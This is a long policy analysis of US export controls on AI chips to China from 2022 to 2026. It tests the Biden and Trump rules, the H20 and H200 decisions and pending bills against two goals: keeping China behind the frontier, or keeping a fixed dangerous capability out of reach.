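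The supply of AI chips is also more concentrated. Dozens of companies sold computers with mass-market processors in the 1990s, and India could build its supercomputers from Western parts. China can't easily do the same with AI chips, because so few companies make the chips or their memory. The United States is also less isolated than it was in 2002, since the Netherlands now blocks some sales of chipmaking machines to China too, but that advantage depends on continued cooperation.

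Enforcement problems have changed less. In the 1990s a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licensing rules, and a Chinese military research institute bought a Sun Microsystems machine through a distributor in Hong Kong. American officials eventually recovered the Sun machine and persuaded Russia to move the IBM computers to a civilian centre. In January 2002 about 700 inspections of exported computers were still overdue, though some of those machines were no longer fast enough to need controls. Recovering a few large computers is much easier than finding hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips.

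Commercial pressure is greater now. Computer companies in the 1990s argued that lost sales would cut their research funding and help foreign competitors, much as Nvidia does today. But in 2004 China bought only about 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components. As consumer chips get faster, a fixed TPP limit will also cover more ordinary products, which gives manufacturers another reason to ask for a higher limit.

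Applied to AI, Goodman and colleagues' test gives different results for different uses. A control can pass if it is meant to keep China from training a model that needs more compute than China can already assemble, or from running millions of copies across its economy. No limit on chip exports can pass if it is meant to prevent a harmful task that a downloaded model can do on a few GPUs, because China can already assemble more compute than the task needs.

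## What US officials said chip controls were for, 2022 to 2025

US officials gave several reasons for restricting AI chips between 2022 and 2025. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wanted the largest possible lead over China, which is a frontier-relative goal. The Commerce Department justified its rules by listing dangerous uses. That sounds like a fixed-capability goal, but the department didn't say how much compute those uses required. In 2025 the Trump administration added aims that fit neither goal, such as keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

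### Sullivan and the largest possible lead

Sullivan announced the change of policy in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule. In the text released by the White House, he described the old policy as a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said the country now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

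Both the old policy and the new one were frontier-relative, because each aimed to keep the US ahead of its competitors, although Sullivan presented the new policy as a break with the pursuit of "relative" advantages. The old policy aimed for a lead of about two generations, while the new one didn't specify how large the lead should be. Neither policy specified anything that China must never be able to do.

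Sullivan called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" because progress in them speeds up work in many other fields, including weapons. If better chips help with almost everything, officials can't list every use they want to prevent, which helps explain why they chose the simpler aim of a general lead.

Sullivan's second purpose for export controls was to harm an adversary and degrade its forces over time. He said Western controls had shown this was possible by forcing Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. This purpose is neither frontier-relative nor fixed-capability, because a government that wants to weaken an opponent's army benefits from any damage, however close the opponent is to the frontier or to a particular capability.

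William Reinsch, a trade specialist, thought this second purpose was the main change. In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, he wrote that Sullivan had abandoned a long-standing policy of strictly controlling a small number of goods. He also complained that Sullivan ignored the cost to American technology companies, which depend on export revenue. That revenue also matters for the lead, because companies use it to develop their next products.

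### The uses listed in the 2022 rule

The Commerce Department gave more specific reasons. In the October 2022 rule, its Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its armed forces, design weapons of mass destruction and monitor its citizens. The table matches these concerns to the two goals.

| What the bureau wanted to limit | Closest goal | Difficulty |
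|---|---|---|
| Design of nuclear weapons and advanced missiles | Fixed-capability | China already had both, so controls could only hinder improvements |
| Faster and more accurate military planning, logistics and autonomous systems | Frontier-relative | The bureau gave no target for the gap |
| Surveillance of Chinese citizens | Fixed-capability | Much of this work doesn't need the newest chips |
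| Production of advanced chips in China | Either | This is a means to the other aims |

Most of these concerns are about China's capabilities improving. The bureau worried that China would make better calculations and quicker decisions, but it didn't identify a level of performance at which the danger would begin. It also cited an American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, although the size of a stockpile depends far more on nuclear material and factories than on computer chips.

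The bureau raised one openly frontier-relative concern in the rule, noting that China intended to become the world leader in AI by 2030. *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a 2023 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, considers the rule alongside the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chipmaking. It concludes that the government wanted both to keep its technological advantage and to stop adversaries from equalling it.

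Helen Toner thinks the controls were poorly suited to their stated purposes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she pointed out that drones carry small chips, not data-centre chips, and that recognising faces or voices doesn't require an enormous cluster. She thought limits on large collections of advanced chips made more sense as a way to stop China from building very advanced AI systems, a goal officials emphasised only later.

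Her objection is weaker for nuclear and missile simulations, which do run on large computers. But Goodman and colleagues had concluded in 1995 that limits on computers could no longer stop a country from designing a working nuclear weapon.

### Whether the controls were narrow

Officials said the controls were limited. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) described them as "targeted updates" covering certain high-end chips with military applications. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, said his aim was to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. The administration's slogan was a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies and free trade in the rest.

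The bureau had already restricted 28 Chinese organisations by name, including four it believed used supercomputers for work on nuclear explosives. The new licence requirement covered few products but applied to every buyer in China, so an internet company needed a licence just as a weapons laboratory did.

One reason the bureau went beyond named buyers was China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. In explaining its limits on Americans who help Chinese chip factories, the bureau argued that this policy made it harder to tell which products were for military use. The same argument supports restricting all sales of advanced chips, so a control justified by military uses holds back China's whole AI industry, as a frontier-relative goal requires.

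A goal with no target encourages officials to expand controls, and they soon did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) again gave China's military modernisation as the reason for new rules in October 2023. According to Mondaq (2023), those rules covered less capable chips and more countries.

Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *"As Large of a Lead as Possible"?*, conclude that Sullivan's phrase describes the Biden administration's technology policy better than "small yard, high fence". They say the policy also had economic aims, such as creating American jobs and gaining leverage over countries that compete unfairly. They think the largest possible lead is a reasonable aim for the United States, since confidence that it would win a war with China may be the best way to deter one. That argument depends on relative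 strength, so it would be just as valid if no Chinese system ever reached a particular danger point.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its most ambitious chip rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) traces the rule to the 2023 controls, which required licences for sales to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Officials feared that Chinese organisations would rent chips there or obtain them through shell companies. To get Nvidia chips, the Emirati company G42 negotiated with US officials for months and eventually sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. The new rule would have replaced many such negotiations with standard terms.

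It divided the world into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan | Essentially unrestricted |
| Second | Most other countries, including India, the UAE and almost two dozen NATO members | About 50,000 advanced GPUs per country through 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States |
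| Third | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

Companies that met strict security standards could buy chips without using up a country's allowance. A qualifying company from a second-tier country could buy up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years. American cloud companies could build data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and first-tier countries combined. They could put no more than 7 per cent in any other country. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs, such as a university might place, needed no licence unless they were for third-tier countries.

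### What the rule was for

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies controls partly by a fixed danger, one that doesn't depend on how far China trails the United States. No other chip rule describes such a danger as clearly. The framework warns that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts laboratory instructions and help them correct mistakes, so that they could make weapons at low cost. It also cites a Department of Homeland Security finding that AI may make weapons of mass destruction easier for groups as well as states to develop.

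The same document gave a frontier-relative reason by quoting the 2018 export control law, under which national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. In the announcement, Sullivan spoke of preserving and extending American AI leadership and keeping the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries.

A third aim was commercial and diplomatic. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the world's AI should run "on American rails". Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that officials wanted other countries to depend on American infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. Dependence was therefore already an aim under Biden, though for second-tier countries, not China.

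The limits on chips suited the second and third aims much better than the first. The rule controlled the weights of some models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that officials considered such models potentially dangerous. Yet a second-tier country could have trained a model at that threshold in about two months by using its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s for a single run, assuming the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

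Even the small orders that needed no licence could have added up to a great deal of compute. In a year, 1,700 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that would be enough within about 18 months to train a model matching one that had originally taken 10²⁶ operations.

Officials could reply that a country's chips would normally be divided among many buyers, and that their main concern was diversion to China. The caps would have helped limit diversion by restricting how many chips any one country could pass on. But limiting diversion would have kept China behind without preventing a laboratory in a second-tier country from training a dangerous model.

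The bureau also set some limits relative to the frontier. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the allowances for approved second-tier companies were one generation behind what the bureau thought necessary to train the most advanced models. Sullivan had rejected this kind of sliding scale for China in 2022, but the rule applied one to much of the rest of the world. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials said they wanted to reduce the risks from the most advanced models and largest clusters "at any given time".

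The percentage limits on cloud companies were relative too. A company with one million controlled chips could have put 70,000 of them in India, and if it grew to ten million, it could have put 700,000 there. The rule would have preserved America's share of the compute while letting the amount elsewhere grow.

### A fixed danger and a moving threshold

The control on model weights shows the mismatch most clearly. It required licences to send the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, to many countries. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries needed a licence only for destinations under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold started at 10²⁶ training operations. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that the rule exempted all open-weight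 models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if the closed model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Winter-Levy notes that the threshold would rise automatically as open-weight models advanced, and that no model then in existence was large enough to need a licence.

Suppose an American company has a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The company needs a licence to send the model's weights to China or any other country under a US arms embargo, as long as every open-weight model is weaker. If a Chinese developer then publishes the weights of a more powerful model with the same ability, anyone can get help making the virus, and the American company no longer needs a licence.

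The exemption is sensible in that controlling a closed model achieves little if terrorists can download a better one, and the company would lose business. But by this reasoning, the government's concern ends when a better open model is released, which is when the danger described in the rule would be greatest. The threshold protected whatever lead closed models had over open ones, and a foreign developer could raise it by publishing a better open model.

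The exemption might even have encouraged developers to publish their weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that a second-tier developer using American-controlled hardware could escape the control on its weights by making them public. Someone trying to keep a capability from terrorists would want to discourage that.

A US control on releasing model weights couldn't have stopped a Chinese laboratory from publishing its own, and a ban on American releases would have greatly harmed researchers and companies. The White House stressed that the rule did not inhibit open publication in any way. Within about a week, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1.

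### The rule's withdrawal

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. They argued more broadly that countries facing American limits would buy from China instead. Winter-Levy reports that the Biden administration saw no evidence that China could export large numbers of AI chips, since China was still smuggling in foreign ones for its own use. Other governments also had reason to object. Poland, for example, was in the second tier despite being a NATO ally.

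On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The administration told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau did not dispute that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons.

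### Dependence, revenue and trade in 2025

The Trump administration's main statement of policy was *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. On chips, the plan had two aims. The first was to deny adversaries advanced compute, with better enforcement and possibly location checks built into chips. This could serve either a frontier-relative or a fixed-capability goal, but the plan set no level of capability that adversaries must not reach. The second aim concerned market share. The United States would export American chips, models and software to friendly countries so that they didn't turn to its rivals.

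The plan dealt with biological weapons and cyberattacks separately from chip controls. It recommended that the government test frontier models for these dangers and that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. It also encouraged open-weight models. This division makes more sense than the Diffusion Rule's, because screening DNA orders can stop someone who already has a capable model. The plan offers little support for the idea that chip controls would keep such models out of reach.

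The stated purpose of controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China to comply with the 2023 limits, changed within months. In April 2025 the government required a licence for it, citing the risk that buyers would use it in a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau had made a similar argument in 2022. In July the administration said it would allow sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

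Lutnick's explanation combined two different aims. Selling China only the fourth-best chip is a sliding scale, with the lag measured in products instead of years. Keeping developers dependent requires selling China enough American chips that it doesn't switch to Huawei's, and the more chips Nvidia sells for that purpose, the less China lags in compute.

According to Toner, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, took this further by defining victory over China as a larger share of the chip market. A shipment of 100,000 chips to China would be a success by that measure but a failure under Sullivan's goal.

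Keeping China dependent on American chips need not conflict with keeping it behind. Toner argues that strict controls on chipmaking machines would preserve that dependence by slowing China's efforts to make its own chips. The United States could then decide how many chips to sell, and could later withhold chips that China still needed. Toner thinks officials neglected these equipment controls while arguing about chips.

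The administration also used chips to raise money and bargain. Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a trade deal in which China agreed to supply rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent. These payments serve neither goal, because they do not change what a Chinese developer can do with the chips.

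The Biden administration had also bargained with chips. It used access to Nvidia chips to make G42 cut its Chinese ties, and its Diffusion Rule offered larger allowances to cooperative governments. Those conditions, however, were meant to keep chips and models away from China. Trading chips to China for magnets may help American industry, but it does not offset the compute that China gains.

The UAE also got much better terms. Toner cites reports of a 2025 deal for hundreds of thousands of next-generation Nvidia chips, several times the country allowance under the Diffusion Rule. Companies defended such deals by saying that China would otherwise supply the chips. Toner rejects this argument because China couldn't make enough of them.

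### Support without an agreed goal

Toner believes there was no agreed goal partly because of politics. Hostility to China was one of the few things people in Washington shared, so they could support a policy that would hurt China without deciding exactly what it should achieve or how to measure success.

In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described several reasons people supported strict controls, based on dozens of interviews. Some expected AI to transform the balance of power within a few years and wanted to keep the most important data centres at home. Others worried about AI safety and feared that a race among many countries would leave less time for careful testing. Traditional national security hawks wanted to preserve an American lead in any technology with military uses. Another group was willing to export chips but wanted political concessions in return.

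These people could all defend the Diffusion Rule. Winter-Levy notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei praised its approach in a joint article with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. The House committee on competition with China also urged the government to proceed. If officials had said the only purpose was to prevent biological terrorism, or only to keep China two years behind, they might have lost some of this support.

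Klumpp and Hensing suggest the vagueness may have been deliberate. They note that the Biden administration never properly defined "national security" or explained what made a technology "critical". Broad terms also let officials respond to new uses of AI without first justifying a new goal. But no source shows that officials chose vague terms to hold a coalition together, and a long negotiation between departments could have produced the same result. Winter-Levy describes the Diffusion Rule as full of compromises from such a negotiation.

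Ambiguity also made the policy easy to redirect. Officials in both administrations said they wanted American leadership, a goal that could justify either refusing chips to China or selling them. The ambiguity made results hard to judge, too. Rhodium Group reported in early 2025 that officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security expected Chinese AI developers to become less competitive as American companies installed newer chips. Researchers could test this prediction, but the test would cover only the frontier-relative goal. A widening gap between American and Chinese developers would not have shown whether terrorists could get AI help with a virus.

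Supporters of chip controls had to choose between their goals when the government decided whether to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. The government could block sales to slow China down, or it could permit sales in order to keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software or to get magnets in exchange.

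## What the chip rules are built to achieve

The design of US chip rules mostly serves a frontier-relative goal. The rules single out China and a few other countries, leave American developers free to advance, and do almost nothing to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's reach. But they aren't designed to maintain a consistent lead. The limits of 2022 and 2023 grew stricter relative to the frontier every year, while the January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 allowed officials to approve much faster chips for China. The November 2026 rule then restricted the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

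### Signs of each goal

Refusing to sell advanced chips to China could serve either goal, so it is weak evidence of which one a government is pursuing. The table lists choices where the two goals would lead to different rules.

| Design choice | To keep a rival behind | To keep a capability out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | The rival and anyone likely to supply it | Everyone who might misuse the capability or release it |
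| What sets the limit | The leader's chips or total compute | The compute that a dangerous model needs |
| How the limit changes | It can rise as the leader advances | It has to fall as algorithms improve |
| Installed chips | They matter less each year | Officials have to find and monitor them |
| The leader's own developers | They stay free to advance | They face the same limit |

The lack of a cap on American training runs is weak evidence of what the chip rules are meant to achieve, because export law gives the Commerce Department power over what leaves the country but little over training at home. Choices that officials could have made either way, such as whether to raise or lower a limit, are better evidence.

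### A fixed limit and a moving frontier

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure that multiplied speed by bit length, much as TPP does, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but had slower links to other chips. The October 2023 rule dropped the data-rate threshold, so the H800 needed a licence too. The new rule also kept the licence requirement for the whole of China, as the National Law Review noted.

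The main limit has stayed at 4,800 ever since, while American chips have become much faster.

| Nvidia chip | First shipped | Approximate TPP | 4,800 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 5,000 | 96% |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 30% |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 13% |

A Chinese buyer limited to chips just under the 4,800 limit would have needed about one to match an A100, but would need seven or eight to match a B200. The rule became stricter relative to the best available chips without any change to its text. That suits a government that wants the largest possible lead, because the gap between the best chips each side can buy keeps growing. Under a policy of staying a fixed number of generations ahead, officials would have raised the limit with each new generation, as they did for computers in the 1990s.

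The same limit became less effective at keeping a fixed capability out of reach. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a chip rated at 4,800 could do about 81 times as much useful training in October 2026 as in October 2022. Officials would have had to lower the limit to about 60 to cancel that out, which is below the rating of the AI processor in many phones. Nobody proposed that, and it would have been absurd as an export control. A limit on single chips is therefore far from able to keep a fixed capability out of reach.

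### The H20 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. Its TPP is about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's, but its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, higher than the H100's. Memory bandwidth matters a great deal for inference (running a finished model), because a chip has to read a language model's weights repeatedly as it produces an answer. The H20 is therefore poor for training but good for inference, a difference that TPP doesn't capture.

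The government could have closed this gap by adding memory speed to the published limits. Instead, in April 2025, it told Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence. In July it reversed course and promised to grant licences.

Neither goal explains well why the United States refused H20 sales to China in April and approved them in July. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, the same chip became about a third more useful for reaching it in those three months, which is a reason for more caution under a fixed-capability goal. A frontier-relative goal allows some loosening as the best chips improve, but at the pace from the H100 to the B200, they get only about 11 per cent faster in three months, which hardly justifies going from refusal to approval. The decisions look more like bargaining, in which a restriction is valuable partly for what China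 or Nvidia will give to have it lifted.

### The H200 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the next relaxation through a published rule. Since January 2026, officials have been able to approve exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. Its TPP is more than six times the H20's.

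The two ceilings seem to follow products already on the market. The rule names AMD's MI325X as another eligible chip, and its TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 are just under the ceilings. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both. Officials set limits on computers in the same way in 2000. The bureau did not estimate what a Chinese developer could train with chips below the ceilings.

According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia therefore can't repeat what it did with the H20 and design a new chip to fit under the ceilings. The eligible chips will fall further behind the frontier each year unless officials write another rule.

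The limit on quantity caps sales of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received. The binding text measures both amounts in total TPP and counts American shipments from the product's first sale up to the date of the application. Suppose American customers have bought two million H200s. Nvidia could send up to one million to China, even if it had sold most of the two million before the rule existed. The allowance grows only while Americans keep buying H200s.

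Each product has its own allowance, so the cap doesn't fix the ratio between the two countries' total compute. Two eligible products give China two allowances, and it would get another if officials later approved a third. The allowances don't rise when American buyers purchase newer chips, or fall to offset chips that China makes, rents or smuggles.

### A lead, a parity ceiling or a trade measure

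One reason the bureau gave for the H200 rule was the need to maintain American "technological superiority", which implies a lead. It also wrote that the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Taken alone, that would allow China to reach parity, which sets *r* at 1 in the ratio used to define the frontier-relative goal. Moolenaar's proposal would set it at 0.1. The United States has about seven times China's compute, so it could let China's total grow sevenfold before China exceeded the parity limit.

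A ceiling that high could still matter. At the low end of IFP's estimates, unrestricted H200 sales would have left the United States with only 1.2 times China's share of the compute produced in 2026. But the rule can't enforce parity, because nobody has to add up China's total compute before approving a licence.

Several conditions protect American customers. An exporter must show that sales to China won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the United States. This helps preserve the American lead, but only a little. If the United States has 7 units of compute and China has 1, an extra half unit for China cuts the ratio from 7 to 4.7. If that half unit is diverted from American customers, the ratio falls to 4.3. Most of the loss comes from China's gain, which the condition doesn't prevent.

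The rule also has features of a trade measure. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but the bureau will consider only exports from the United States and still presumes denial for shipments from anywhere else. An independent American laboratory must also test each shipment in the United States before export. A chip bound for China therefore has to pass through the United States, where the government can charge the 25 per cent tariff described in Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Testing also has a security purpose because it confirms that a chip is no faster than its maker claims.

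In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", which supports a sliding scale, and that the chip sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, which is a commercial aim. The rule is best understood as serving both purposes, since it keeps China about a generation behind in the chips it can buy and earns money from the older ones. The parity wording describes an outcome officials wanted to avoid, but the rule includes no way to detect whether that outcome is approaching.

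A few of the rule's conditions concern particular dangers. The exporter must confirm that the chips aren't for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and the buyer must keep banned users from using them remotely. If the buyer rents out computing time, the exporter must also verify that nobody will pass weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, that would stop a laboratory that rents H200s from such a buyer from publishing an open-weight model trained on them. This condition is closer to a fixed-capability control than anything else in the rule, but it applies only where the chips are for rent, and it depends on promises that American officials would struggle to check inside China.

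### What Nvidia has sold

The bureau expected the H200 rule to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year. Outsiders can't easily tell how many the bureau has approved or refused, because export law keeps individual applications confidential.

Judging by sales figures, the rule seems to have had little effect so far. As of April 2026, Beijing hadn't let companies buy any H200s. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. That revenue doesn't measure how much compute Chinese developers gained, because the compute a dollar buys varies widely by chip.

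A rule that permits sales can leave China with no more chips than a ban would. The rule's design still matters, because Beijing could change its mind and Nvidia could apply again under the existing terms.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could usually rent the same chip in another country. This was possible because the US Bureau of Industry and Security had issued an opinion in January 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, a view it confirmed in 2014 (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

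The new rule leaves most of that opinion in place and controls the chips instead. A supplier that knows a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo needs a licence to send advanced chips there, wherever the site is. Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold also applies to the combined total of data centres that share work over a network. The control also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Sites that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

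Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would perform nearly 10²⁵ operations in a year and could repeat the training of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models of early 2026, in about seven months. A Chinese company could also rent up to the threshold at each of several sites that don't share work. That would be awkward for a single training run but simple for inference.

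The threshold makes sense if officials want to stop Chinese laboratories from matching training runs that use 100,000 chips. It makes much less sense as protection against a dangerous capability, because the compute below it is enough to train models that were recently near the frontier. Like the limit of 4,800, the threshold is fixed. Each year it will be smaller relative to the largest American clusters, but better algorithms will let a customer do more with the compute it allows.

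The rule aims to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This fits the rule's aim because those systems use a lot of compute but don't compete with the leading American models.

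The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American-headquartered companies can still receive chips there without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. The rule doesn't limit how much compute the five countries may have, so the bureau is evidently concerned with where the chips go next. If it were worried about what a Malaysian or Brazilian developer might train, it would have no reason to exempt chips in American-owned data centres, since the owners could rent them to that developer.

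The rule also supports the same conclusion by rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the licence category for model weights, which was the only part of the chip rules aimed directly at trained models. Officials kept some other provisions, and they could have kept this category while dropping the country limits.

The rule is too new for anyone to measure its effect. It came into force immediately, without the usual public comment period. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) notes that agencies normally take this shortcut only when they judge that waiting would cause harm. In the same month, however, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) delayed until 10 January 2027 a different rule, which would extend restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. The delay matters less for AI chips than for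 other goods because the chip rules already cover any company with a Chinese parent. Still, the administration would have had little reason to wait if its only goal were to widen the gap.

### Bills before Congress

Congress is close to making parts of this policy harder to reverse. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks secured a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China objected to the plan to add three export control measures to that bill. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

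| Bill | What it would do | Effect on the two goals |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, such as the B200, to China for at least 18 months; restrict remote access; give Congress 30 days to block other licences | Preserves a lead in chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | Could help with either |
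| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar controls | Slows China's own production |

The 18-month minimum suggests a frontier-relative goal. By mid-2028 Blackwell chips will be well behind the best American ones, so a government that wants to keep China a few generations back could safely let the ban lapse. A government that wants to keep China from reaching a fixed capability would have more reason to keep the ban at that point. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given model will fall about fivefold over those 18 months, so each Blackwell chip will bring a buyer closer to that model than it would have at the start.

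The power to block licences could matter more than the ban. The administration was able to restrict the H20 chip in April and approve it in July because it didn't need anyone else's consent. A 30-day review wouldn't stop the administration from bargaining with chips, but it would give the members of Congress who care most about the lead a chance to object.

The Chip Security Act is the only one of the three that a fixed-capability policy would clearly need, since officials can't limit what a cluster trains unless they know where it is. Nvidia has already begun to move in this direction, announcing on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt software that can track their processors for government audits. But knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is computing.

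### What the rules leave out

Neither the existing rules nor the three bills would recover AI chips already in China. The November rule covers some installed chips, because foreign data centres need a licence to keep serving Chinese customers above the threshold. The MATCH Act would affect installed chipmaking machines, because machines such as ASML's need regular servicing and the company would have to get permission to provide it. AI chips need no comparable support from their maker. Failing to recover the chips in China is tolerable for a frontier-relative goal but may make a fixed-capability goal unachievable.

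Small clusters are also mostly uncontrolled. In much of the world, a buyer with no ties to an embargoed country can purchase eight H100s, enough to run a frontier-level open-weight model, without a licence. Consumer hardware is almost entirely uncontrolled. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card slightly exceeded the limit of 4,800, so the company made a version for China that fell just below it. Several such cards together can run a capable model, and no rule limits how many a person may own.

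The chip rules don't limit what American developers train or publish. They wouldn't prevent an American company from publishing the weights of a model that helps people make a biological weapon, though other laws might apply.

Chatham House argues that chip controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI because developers can get more from the chips they have. It wants governments to add compute thresholds for training, limits on the use of finished models, and checks on cloud customers. Its main example is DeepSeek's cheap training, which is good evidence that a chip limit can't stop developers from reaching a given capability, but weaker evidence against a policy of keeping China behind. The added controls would bring US policy closer to a fixed-capability goal only if they also covered American models and the small clusters used to run them.
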